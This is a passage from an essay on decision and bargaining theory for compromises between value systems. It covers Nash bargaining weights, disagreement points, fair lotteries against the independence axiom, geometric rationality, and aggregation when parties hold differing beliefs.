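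Oesterheld objects to range normalization with the example of a beggar and a millionaire who have different preferences. If the compromise counts their preferences equally, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives very little in return. The problem remains even when resources are equal. Suppose one agent cares almost exclusively about a state of the world that is rarely attainable, while another divides outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect the probability of a good outcome. On a 0-to-1 scale, the second agent nearly always has more at stake, so the compromise mostly serves her. She may well be happy to adopt range normalization, but if she does so because it favours her, she can infer little from her choice about what the first agent will do.

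### The weights implied by the Nash solution

We can avoid these failures by choosing an outcome first and deriving the weights from it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced one way to choose the outcome, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. In the original example, the product of Alice's and Bob's gains is (5 − *w*²)(2*w* − √10), which is largest when *w* is about 1.92. Alice and Bob then each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and their utilities are 11.31 and 3.84. If we swap their resources, *w* rises to 2.72 and their utilities are 7.62 and 5.43.

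These weights have a simple relation to the gains. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be Alice's and Bob's gains at the Nash solution, and consider a tiny shift along the Pareto frontier that lowers Alice's utility by δ and raises Bob's by ε.

1. The shift changes the product *g*₁*g*₂ by about ε*g*₁ − δ*g*₂. The product is already at its maximum, so this change must be zero, and δ/ε = *g*₁/*g*₂.
2. The outcome also maximizes the weighted sum *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂, so the shift can't change that either. Therefore *w*₂ε = *w*₁δ, and *w*₂/*w*₁ = δ/ε.
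3. Together, these give *w*₂/*w*₁ = *g*₁/*g*₂, or *w*₁*g*₁ = *w*₂*g*₂.

Each party's weight is inversely proportional to her gain over the disagreement point, so the weights also depend on that point. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, so Bob's weight is about 1.92 times Alice's. With more than two parties, the same reasoning applies to every pair, provided the frontier is smooth.

The size of a gain depends on the units, so giving the most weight to whoever gains least is less perverse than it may seem. If we multiply Bob's utility by 10, his gain becomes ten times as large and his weight a tenth of what it was, and nobody's behaviour changes. The weights convert all the gains to a scale on which they are equal. Rachmilevitch, an economist who studies bargaining, credits Lloyd Shapley with proving in 1969 that the Nash solution is the only one unaffected by the choice of units that is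 both utilitarian and egalitarian on some scale, meaning that on that scale it maximizes the total and gives everyone the same gain. This doesn't show that the solution is fair, because we can find the right scale only after we know the outcome.

Treutlein argues for the Nash solution mostly from axioms. The outcome should be efficient, should not depend on the units of utility, and should give each party the same result if we relabel the parties. He also finds it appealing that if some parties' utilities are fixed and the others renegotiate, the others should end up where they were. Together these conditions imply the Nash solution. However, the relabelling condition concerns only what the parties could receive and ignores what each contributes.

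In another of his examples, three parties would get 3 units each on their own. Parties 1 and 2 can do a lot for each other and for party 3, who can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 a utility of 4.33 each and party 3 5.67. Party 3 works only for herself and gains twice as much as either of the others, who could have had 5 each by trading without her. All three participation constraints hold, so even admissible weights can give some parties grounds for complaint.

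### Equal gains

Oesterheld would choose the weights so that every party expects the same gain from the compromise. Alice and Bob each gain 0.89 if Bob's weight is 2.03 times Alice's. Unlike the Nash solution, this result depends on the units. If we multiplied Bob's utility by 10, equal gains would require a utility of 12.15 for Alice and 3.38 for Bob in the old units. Oesterheld accepts this because a mistake about the units may divide the gains badly but can't leave anyone worse off, whereas a mistake in a plain sum of utilities can.

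He also admits that the condition is underspecified, since it isn't obvious what to compare the compromise with. The simplest comparison is between everyone compromising and nobody doing so. An evidential decision theorist might prefer to compare what she expects if she cooperates with what she expects if she defects, but this is hard to calculate. A third option is to compare the full compromise with one in which the others go ahead without her and leave her utility function out of their sum.

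Equal gains may also be the wrong target when parties have unequal power. Suppose the millionaire has 99 units and the beggar has 1, and they can raise the total to 110 by cooperating. With equal gains, they get 104 and 6. With gains proportional to what they bring, they get 108.9 and 1.1. Both would accept either division, so we can't use the participation constraints to choose between them. Oesterheld leans towards proportional gains and mentions the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member adds to a group, as a possible model.

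One of Treutlein's reasons involves parties with the same values. If another party already represents my values in the compromise, my joining may add nothing to what those values receive. Treutlein considers three parties, two of whom share a utility function, and one unit of utility to divide between the shared values and the third party's values. If each party must gain equally, the shared values get half, as they would with only one adherent. The Nash solution gives them two thirds, because their gain appears twice in the product of gains. Treutlein thinks this is right, but the answer then depends on how we count parties, which is difficult when a value system's adherents are scattered over an unknown number of civilizations.

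### What would happen without a compromise?

All these rules require a disagreement point. In ordinary bargaining, it is what happens if the talks fail, but distant parties don't hold talks.

The most natural candidate is selfish play, in which each party pursues only her own values. Treutlein notes that the parties would plausibly do this if they saw no connection between their decisions. If utilities are additively separable, selfish play is also easy to identify, because each party's best action for herself doesn't depend on what the others do. An evidential argument also supports it. If the parties' decisions are perfectly correlated, an agent who refuses to compromise should expect all the others to refuse too, which would result in selfish play.

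In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases in which the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what she will do if they fail to agree, knowing that this choice affects the bargain. The parties then apply the Nash solution, with the outcome of these threats as the disagreement point. Threats matter a great deal when one party can actively harm another, but they make no difference to Alice and Bob, because the two already do nothing for each other when they act selfishly.

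In Treutlein's example, two parties get 3 each from selfish play, but one can threaten an act that would leave her with 2 and the other with −3. The Nash solution gives both parties 4 if gains are measured from selfish play. If they are measured from the threatened outcome, the threatener gets 4.75 and her victim gets 2.5, which leaves the victim worse off than if neither had considered a compromise.

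Nash supported this solution with axioms, one of which is that a party can't benefit from having fewer strategies. But a threatener has to carry out her threat if the other party refuses, even though this hurts her too. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when two parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. Parties who never interact can't do either. Treutlein adds that rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, and that evidential cooperation involves no explicit threats.

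Treutlein can't rule threats out entirely, though. If the victim believes that her refusal is evidence that the other party will carry out the threat, her best choice is to join the compromise, and Treutlein proves that such beliefs can be consistent with everyone choosing optimally. But it is hard to see why she should believe this. If the other party reasons as she does, her refusal is evidence that the other party will also refuse to compromise, and someone who refuses has no obvious reason to spend resources on a punishment that nobody will observe.

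The third candidate is that the others compromise without you. Treutlein shows why this can leave you much worse off than selfish play. Parties 1 and 2 can each pursue their own projects, which happen to benefit party 3, or they can pursue a goal they share, which does not benefit party 3. They can also choose an option that is good for all three.

| What parties 1 and 2 do | Party 1's utility | Party 2's utility | Party 3's utility |
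|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own projects | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Choose the option that is good for all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

If selfish play is the disagreement point, party 3 can insist on at least 15. But she gets 15 only if the other two don't cooperate, and she can't stop them from cooperating. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using selfish play. He suggests assigning each party the most she could get alone if the others made whatever efficient compromises were worst for her. This gives all three parties 5 in the example. The Nash solution then gives them 7, 7 and 11, so party 3 gets less than under selfish play but much more than if the others had excluded her. He proposes this disagreement point partly to make the compromise stable, but the compromise isn't stable here, since parties 1 and 2 could still get 8 each by leaving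 party 3 out.

Oesterheld argues against excluding others because an agent who finds a pretext for leaving someone out has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are finding pretexts for leaving her out. Exclusion is also an odd response to party 3's refusal, since nobody can see it. The others could exclude her only because they predicted that she wouldn't cooperate, or because they never intended to include her.

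These candidates need not all play the same role. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish what the parties get if no group forms from what some of them could get by going off on their own. On their axioms, we should subtract each party's payoff when no group forms from its utility before maximizing the product, while what some parties could get on their own only sets a minimum that the bargain has to meet. They quote an argument by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton that a threat to walk away is credible only if walking away leaves the bargainer better off than the deal on offer, so a worse alternative should give a bargainer no leverage.

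The difference can be large. Suppose a deadlock would leave both Alice and Bob with nothing, but Alice could walk away and get 10 alone, and Bob could get 3.16. If these amounts only set minimums, we should maximize the product of their full utilities, (15 − *w*²) × 2*w*. The best value of *w* is √5, which gives Alice exactly 10 and Bob 4.47. Alice got 11.31 when we subtracted what each could get alone before multiplying.

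Distant parties can't reach a deadlock that leaves their resources idle, so selfish play seems to be what happens if no group forms, and we should subtract the payoffs from it. Exclusion would then matter only as a constraint. But the constraints conflict in the three-party example. Party 3 wants at least 15, parties 1 and 2 can secure 8 each without her, and no outcome satisfies all three. Ray and Vohra's model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nobody does worse by going off alone than if no group forms.

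The right disagreement point for a party depends on what her refusal to join indicates about the others' choices. If nearly everyone else would refuse too, she should compare joining with everyone acting selfishly. If most of the others would go ahead anyway, she should compare joining with how her values would fare under a compromise made without her.

### Losses here and gains elsewhere

A party may have reason to accept the weights even if she loses from one exchange. Oesterheld points out that a compromise that is bad for her values in this universe may be good for them in others. Participation constraints apply to the total gain she expects across all locations, so she shouldn't demand a gain in each one.

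Suppose both versions of the Alice and Bob problem occur equally often in different parts of a large universe. In the first, Alice's side has 10 units and Bob's has 5, and in the second, the amounts are reversed. Variance normalization gives Bob's values 2.5 times the weight of Alice's. Under these weights, Alice's values lose 1.25 units in each case of the first version and gain 3.75 in each case of the second, while Bob's gain 1.84 and 0.53, respectively. On average, Alice's values gain 1.25 and Bob's about 1.18, so both sides should accept these weights, although Alice would have rejected them if only the first version occurred. Across both versions, any *w* between 1.91 and 2.74 is admissible, including the value given by range normalization.

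This reply also explains why local information should rarely change the weights. To learn that a compromise is bad for her values overall, an agent would need to know what decisions cooperators face throughout the multiverse and how those decisions affect her values. Finding that she is unusually rich, or that her neighbours want something she dislikes, tells her only about one place. (Accepting a loss because of an earlier commitment, even after learning that there will be no gains elsewhere to make up for it, is a different matter.)

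The gains elsewhere have to be real, however, and it is easy to assume gains that don't exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk post describes two invented value systems, Straightforwardism, whose priorities most others share, and Complicatedism, whose priorities few others share or understand. Complicatedists might support a popular project that is slightly bad by their own values, reasoning that if they are conscientious enough to do this, agents well placed to help Complicatedism will be equally conscientious. The post calls this reasoning sound in theory but risky. If even Complicatedists put all their effort into the popular project and never check whether they could do more for some other neglected value system, they have little reason to expect anyone else to check whether they could do more for Complicatedism.

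## Fair lotteries and whether a compromise must obey expected utility

Participation constraints depend on each party's expected utility, so a lottery can satisfy every party's constraint even if none of its outcomes would satisfy them all. A group could then have reason to prefer the lottery to each of its possible outcomes, which an expected utility maximizer never does. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a fair-minded evaluator should sometimes have this preference, and that Harsanyi was therefore wrong to hold groups to the same axioms as individuals.

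### One good and two claims

Suppose Mei and Ravi have equal claims to an indivisible good, such as a donated kidney. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. An evaluator who treats them alike is indifferent between giving it to Mei and giving it to Ravi. By independence, she can replace one of these options with the other inside a lottery without changing the lottery's value. If she replaces Ravi with Mei in a coin flip between them, Mei gets the kidney for certain, so the flip is exactly as good as giving it to her. Diamond objected that the flip is better because it gives Ravi a "fair shake".

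Many people share this intuition. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* cites Mark Machina's example of a mother with one present and two children, who would rather draw lots than pick a child. Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) cites the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot.

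Some reasons for drawing lots are compatible with independence. For instance, lotteries leave less room for bribery and prejudice, and an evaluator who adds up utilities can value them for that because it changes the outcomes. Diamond, however, claims that the coin flip is better even if it changes only the chances.

Diamond accepted the axioms for individuals. Mei prefers getting the kidney for certain, Ravi prefers the flip, and both can maximize expected utility. Ex ante Pareto doesn't conflict with preferring the flip either, because Mei and Ravi disagree about it. Diamond objected to independence in the evaluator's own ranking. But Mongin and Pivato show that rejecting independence isn't enough to let her prefer the flip. *Statewise dominance* requires her to prefer one option to another if its result is better however the uncertainty turns out, and a similar principle requires her to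 be indifferent if the results are always equally good. However the coin lands, either Mei or Ravi gets the kidney, and she considers those results equally good. So the flip is no better than giving the kidney to Mei. Many decision theorists who reject independence still accept statewise dominance, so Diamond's supporters have to give up more than they might expect.

### Equal chances and equal results

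The flip gives Mei and Ravi equal chances, but the result is as unequal as before. An evaluator who cares about equal results conflicts with ex ante Pareto instead, as did the one who looked only at the worse-off person. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin flip determines which of two people gets 81 units of utility and which gets 9. In a second lottery, the same flip determines who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person's expected utility is 45 in the first lottery and 44.5 in the second, so ex ante Pareto rules out ranking the second higher, even though its results are more equal.

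Ex post Pareto allows an evaluator to prefer the second lottery even though both people prefer the first. However the coin lands, one person does better under the first lottery and the other does better under the second, so they never agree on which result is better. If the evaluator scores each result by adding the square roots of the two utilities, the first lottery always scores √81 + √9 = 12 and the second always scores √64 + √25 = 13, so she prefers the second.

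Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato quote, think an evaluator is right to care about how equal the final outcomes are: "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". They note that such an evaluator typically spends more on preventing pandemics and terrorist attacks, which threaten everyone slightly but harm a few people very badly. Her view can conflict with Diamond's concern for equal expectations. Suppose Mei could have 3 and Ravi 1 for certain, or a fair coin could decide which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The coin would equalize their expectations at 2 but always produce a more unequal result.

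Traders have little use for the evaluator who cares about results, since she might choose a policy that gives each of them lower expected utility. Diamond's objection is more relevant to them because it is compatible with ex ante Pareto.

### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies

In 1975 Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought serious policy decisions called for the strictest standards, and Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, describes the expected utility axioms as "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what rationality requires of a group. Sen seems right. Independence appeals to individuals because only one outcome of a lottery will happen, and its value shouldn't depend on the outcomes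 that don't. But if fairness matters, its value can depend on them, since someone who had a real chance and lost has less to complain about than someone who never had one.

Harsanyi also argued that genes and accidents of life already distribute advantages at random, as a lottery would. He saw no reason why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than this natural one, just as nobody thinks that randomly reshuffling everyone's genes would make the world fairer.

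Epstein and Segal answer that a group should toss a coin only if it is otherwise indifferent between the options. If nature's lottery has already given everyone a fair chance, people's claims are no longer equal, and a second lottery could make things worse. They think such cases are a problem for the utilitarian instead. Suppose surgeons could transplant organs without cost or risk. When somebody's organ failed, the state could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap with the patient. An evaluator who adds up utilities is indifferent between forcing the swap and doing nothing, but Epstein and Segal's evaluator can object to it.

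The philosopher John Broome defended the axioms in another way, by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. If Ravi loses a fair toss, he only misses out on the kidney, but if the evaluator gives it to Mei outright, he is also treated unfairly. Suppose this unfairness lowers his utility by 0.2. Giving Mei the kidney outright then yields a total utility of 0.8, while the toss yields 1, so the evaluator can prefer the toss and still maximize a sum of utilities.

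We could explain away any violation of independence by describing the outcomes finely enough. Broome therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But then we must decide whether fairness matters before we can tell whether somebody has violated independence, so the axiom no longer helps us decide whether fairness matters. Harsanyi's theorem also requires the evaluator to rank every lottery over the redescribed outcomes. One of these lotteries would be certain to yield "Mei gets the kidney after a fair toss", which is hard to make sense of, because Mei can't be certain to win a fair toss.

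Broome's proposal is less helpful for a compromise between value systems. An agent who only wants more art to exist loses the same amount of art whether the others pass her over or she loses a coin toss. Unless she also minds unfairness, her utility function doesn't count being passed over as an extra harm.

### Tossing the coin again

Another reply is that an evaluator who prefers fair lotteries can't stick to their results. Suppose Mei wins the toss. The evaluator can now give Mei the kidney or toss again, and she has already said she prefers a toss to giving it to Mei outright. So she tosses again after every result and never gives the kidney to anyone.

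This happens only if she evaluates the situation as though she had never tossed the coin. A footnote by Epstein and Segal gives an example of the harm this would do. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and the evaluator also has two units of money to distribute. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. An evaluator who maximizes the product of their expected utilities tosses a coin for the health and plans to give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 5 + 2 = 7.

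If Mei wins and the evaluator starts afresh, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, but giving Ravi all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the evaluator abandons the plan. The same would happen in reverse if Ravi won. Each person therefore gets 10 half the time and 3 half the time, an expectation of 6.5, whereas keeping to the plan would have given each an expectation of 7.

Epstein and Segal's solution is to keep counting what might have happened. The coin could have given Mei 2 and Ravi 12, and there was a half chance of that. If the evaluator now gives Mei *u*₁ and Ravi *u*₂, their expected utilities as seen from before the toss are (*u*₁ + 2)/2 and (*u*₂ + 12)/2. Multiplying these together, and dropping a constant and a common factor, gives

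*u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂.

Under this formula, keeping to the plan scores 172 and giving Ravi all the money scores 156, so she no longer wants to change her mind. Mei's utility now gets extra weight because she would have done badly if the coin had landed the other way.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, thinks this kind of solution has a high price. His target is an evaluator who maximizes

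*f*(expected well-being of person 1) + *f*(expected well-being of person 2) + …,

where *f* has diminishing returns. Let *f* be the square root, and suppose that after a coin toss she can either give both people 4 units or give the winner 9 and the loser nothing. At that point she chooses 4 each, because √4 + √4 is greater than √9 + √0. Yet both would have expected 4.5 if she had always favoured the winner. She satisfies ex ante Pareto in every single choice, but her choices taken together leave everyone expecting less.

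She could be *resolute* and carry out the plan that looked best before the toss. Gustafsson objects that the choice of which earlier moment to plan from is arbitrary. If each agent plans from the first choice she faces, and different agents would act after heads and after tails, both agents still choose to give each person 4. If everyone plans from the beginning of time, it is unclear what people could expect then, since they might never have existed. A resolute evaluator also knowingly gives one person 9 and another nothing when she could have given each 4, which defeats the purpose of a theory that favours the worse off.

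That last problem needn't worry traders, who want to raise their own expected utilities rather than help whoever is worse off. Deciding which moment they should plan from is harder for them, because distant parties never met to agree on a plan.

### Alternatives to the weighted sum

Epstein and Segal replace independence for the group with two other conditions. *Randomization preference* says that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries and its members disagree about them, it prefers an equal mixture to either. *Mixture symmetry* says that if the group is indifferent between *p* and *q*, it doesn't matter whether a mixture gives *p* a chance of 1/3 and *q* a chance of 2/3, or the reverse. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities:

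*W* = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ + ∑ᵢ *b*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

We can see why a quadratic function works by gradually changing the mixture from *p* to *q*, which makes the value of *W* trace out a parabola. If *p* and *q* are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends, so it is symmetric about the halfway point. Randomization preference requires this point to be the peak.

For two people whom the group treats alike, one such function is λ(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1. Giving Mei the kidney scores λ, and tossing a coin scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher. As λ approaches 1, the function approaches (*u*₁ + *u*₂)², which ranks options the same way as the equally weighted sum.

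These functions require more information than a sum does. Adding 10 to all of Mei's utilities never changes which option has the greatest total. But if λ is 0, after that change giving her the kidney scores 2 × 11 × 0 = 0, while giving it to Ravi scores 2 × 10 × 1 = 20. The group therefore has to know each person's zero point, as well as how their units compare.

Marc Fleurbaey's rule, which he proposed in 2010, keeps expected utility theory for the group and limits ex ante Pareto instead. For each outcome, the evaluator finds the utility *e* such that it would be just as good if everyone had *e*. She then ranks lotteries by the expected value of *e*. If she compares outcomes by adding square roots, then for two people

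*e* = ((√*u*₁ + √*u*₂)/2)².

Her ranking respects unanimous preferences when everyone faces the same risk or nobody faces any, but it can go against them in other cases. For example, she values the lottery over 81 and 9 at 36 and the one over 64 and 25 at 42.25, although both people prefer the first. She is also indifferent to Diamond's coin flip, since *e* is 0.25 whoever gets the kidney. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse raise another difficulty for any evaluator who starts from final outcomes, which is that an outcome under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. Her ranking may therefore change each time somebody adds a detail.

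Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that can value both equal chances and equal results. It uses several sets of weights, each of which gives a weight to every combination of a person and a coin result. The rule calculates the weighted average of the utilities under each set and keeps the lowest average. The last row of the table uses four sets of weights from Mongin and Pivato, who point out that it isn't clear how to choose the weights. Scores are comparable only within a row.

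| Rule | Mei gets the good | A coin decides who gets it | A coin decides whether both get one or neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, with λ = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product of expected utilities | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fleurbaey's rule, with square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lowest weighted average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The product of expected utilities is one of Epstein and Segal's functions when there are two people, but not when there are three. For example, lotteries with expected utilities of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. A mixture with a 2/3 chance of the first lottery has a product of 5.33, while one with a 2/3 chance of the second has a product of 5.56. Mixture symmetry requires these two values to be equal.

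### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant defends a product rule in a series of posts on "geometric rationality", which *Unpacking geometric rationality* tries to explain in simpler terms. On his account, a group maximizes the geometric average of its members' expected utilities,

(expected *u*₁)^*p*₁ × (expected *u*₂)^*p*₂ × …,

where the exponents *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on add up to 1. With equal exponents this ranks options by their product, as the Nash bargaining solution does if we measure utilities from the disagreement point.

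His main example is a married couple. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. The following utilities fit the story, with California worth 2 to her and 10 to him.

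| Policy | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Independence forbids this reversal, since both options gain the same chance of California. A critic might try to exploit the couple by offering, when the job falls through, to let them switch to Boston for a penny, since they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because their policy is to compensate her for the good chance he had, and they still count that chance after it has gone. They are *updateless*: they follow the policy that was best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning facts that make following it worse for them.

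The couple could make the same choices by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose her utility gets 3.4 times the weight of his, which is the ratio of their expected utilities under the chosen policy. Then California scores highest and Atlanta beats Boston. They can fix these weights before hearing about the job and never revise them. The violation of independence appears only when we compare them with an otherwise identical couple who never had a chance of going to California and would have chosen different weights.

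*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* tentatively suggests that an economy violates independence but is still a fairly stable optimizer. People who care a lot about a possible event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy produces even when the event doesn't occur. But if everyone can trade insurance in advance, the resulting plan is efficient and maximizes one weighted sum across all events. The prospect of the event changes the weights, which then stay fixed whether or not it happens.

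### A coin flip that both parties accept

Bargainers can want a lottery even if they care nothing about fairness. Suppose two parties can achieve utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and each needs an expected utility of at least 0.3 to take part. If either outcome were certain, the party getting 0 would refuse. A fair coin flip gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both accept. They would also accept any other lottery that gives each party at least a 30% chance of winning.

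No fixed weighted sum ranks these lotteries above both sure outcomes. If party 1 wins with probability *p*, the weighted sum is *w*₁*p* + *w*₂(1 − *p*), which is never more than the larger weight. With equal weights, all the options tie, so maximizing the sum allows the coin flip but also allows giving everything to party 1.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) describes two AIs with incompatible goals. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other if at least 60% becomes staples. Dividing the universe equally is useless to both. They could hand over their resources to a new AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, but it would pursue whichever goal had the higher weighted chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. With equal weights and chances of 90% for paperclips and 89% for staples, it would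 make only paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the new AI violates the axioms of expected utility.

The example shows that the two AIs can't find an acceptable deal by choosing weights and leaving the rest to the new AI, but the new AI needn't violate the axioms. The two AIs could toss a coin they both trust and, depending on the result, build an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips or only staples. The lottery would be part of their agreement, and the AI they built would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

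### Do the parties need independence?

Each party wants as much expected utility as she can get, so she has reason to want an efficient policy. She has no similar reason to want the group's ranking of every imaginable lottery to satisfy independence. The rule "toss a coin if neither party would accept the sure outcomes" violates independence when we treat it as a group preference, but no alternative would be better for both parties. Harsanyi could call the group irrational for violating independence, but its members could reply that the rule gets them what they want.

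The parties have reason to care whether the group carries out its policy. Suppose each party gets 0.3 if they stop cooperating, and party 2 loses the toss but can still withdraw. She prefers 0.3 to nothing, so she withdraws, and party 1 would do the same after losing. Both can foresee this, so each expects 0.3 rather than 0.5, and the toss gains them nothing. If the group instead keeps tossing until nobody objects, and each toss uses up some of the resources, they may end up with even less.

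An agent who satisfies independence avoids one source of such failures, since she can ignore chances that have passed and still carry out her original plan. That makes her a good choice for implementing an agreement, even if the parties reached it by some other rule. Agents who violate independence can be equally reliable, but they have to remember what might have happened and keep giving it weight.

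AIs that can merge might solve the problem by building such an agent, but distant parties have to implement the agreement themselves. If a party controls an indivisible resource and tosses a coin for it, she has to give it up if she loses, even though keeping it would serve her own values better and nobody else could observe what she did.

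## When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities for each lottery, as Mei and Ravi did when they both thought the coin was fair. Many real options don't come with agreed probabilities. Two people can know exactly what a policy would do in rain and in dry weather, and still disagree about how likely rain is.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such options. In his theory, a *prospect* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world but does not include probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among prospects satisfy certain axioms acts as though she assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and maximized expected utility. Her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely, but another person's preferences may imply different ones.

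### Why the weighted sum breaks down

Suppose party 1 gives rain a probability of 0.9 and party 2 gives it 0.1. An evaluator also satisfies Savage's axioms, with a probability *q* for rain and a utility function *U*. If she respects unanimous preferences among prospects, then by much the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, she must value each prospect at a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, apart from a constant. For a prospect that yields outcome *x* in rain and *y* in dry weather, that sum is

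*a*₁[0.9*u*₁(*x*) + 0.1*u*₁(*y*)] + *a*₂[0.1*u*₂(*x*) + 0.9*u*₂(*y*)].

We can group the terms by weather instead of by party:

[0.9*a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + 0.1*a*₂*u*₂(*x*)] + [0.1*a*₁*u*₁(*y*) + 0.9*a*₂*u*₂(*y*)].

Her own expected utility is *qU*(*x*) + (1 − *q*)*U*(*y*), and the two expressions must match for every choice of *x* and *y*. So *U* must be proportional to both 0.9*a*₁*u*₁ + 0.1*a*₂*u*₂ and 0.1*a*₁*u*₁ + 0.9*a*₂*u*₂, again apart from constants. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal, party 1 counts nine times as much as party 2 in the first sum and a ninth as much in the second. Unless one party's utility function is a multiple of the other's plus a constant, *U* can satisfy both conditions only if *a*₁ or *a*₂ is zero.

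Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that when the parties' beliefs and tastes vary independently enough, the weaker Pareto conditions make one party a dictator, and strong Pareto can't be satisfied at all. If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities factor out and Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they have the same tastes, the utilities factor out and the evaluator's probabilities are an average of theirs.

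Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had reached a similar conclusion about procedures for combining opinions. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any probabilities on which everyone agrees, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. Only procedures that take the group's beliefs from a single member meet these conditions. Mongin's result applies to one group with fixed preferences, so it doesn't depend on how a procedure would treat other groups.

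*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists ways to avoid the impossibility that either relax the demands on the group's rationality or weaken the Pareto condition. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility remains even if we relax the rationality demands by weakening Savage's counterpart to independence to statewise dominance. The proof does fail if the evaluator's utility for an outcome can depend on the weather, because she can then use one sum when it rains and the other when it is dry. Mongin and others object that her preferences would then no longer determine a unique set of probabilities, so we couldn't say what she believes.

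Vague beliefs don't help much either. Some economists model a person with vague beliefs as having a range of plausible probabilities and preferring one prospect to another only if it is better under all of them. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the evaluator can then give everyone a positive weight only if the ranges overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows some probabilities to be more plausible than others, and finds that the parties must still agree on the most plausible one. If one party's best guess is a 50% chance of rain and another's is 51%, the evaluator has to ignore one party, even if both take a wide range of other figures seriously.

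### Agreement for opposite reasons

Respecting every unanimous preference may be a mistake. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If each thinks he has an 85% chance, each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel. Both want to fight, so ex ante Pareto requires the evaluator to approve, although their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

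The gentlemen disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likely, and because the two disagreements cancel, they prefer the same option. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that an evaluator needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that unanimous preference alone isn't one. She has to look at why they prefer it, and here their reasons contradict each other, even if both men are rational.

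Spurious unanimity can still favour the better option. In an example of Mongin and Pivato's, a prospect gives one party 20 and the other −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Each party assigns a probability of 0.6 to the state in which she gets 20, so each expects 8 and prefers the prospect to getting 0 for certain. Their reasons conflict, but the total is 10 in either state, so someone who adds up utilities would also approve. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

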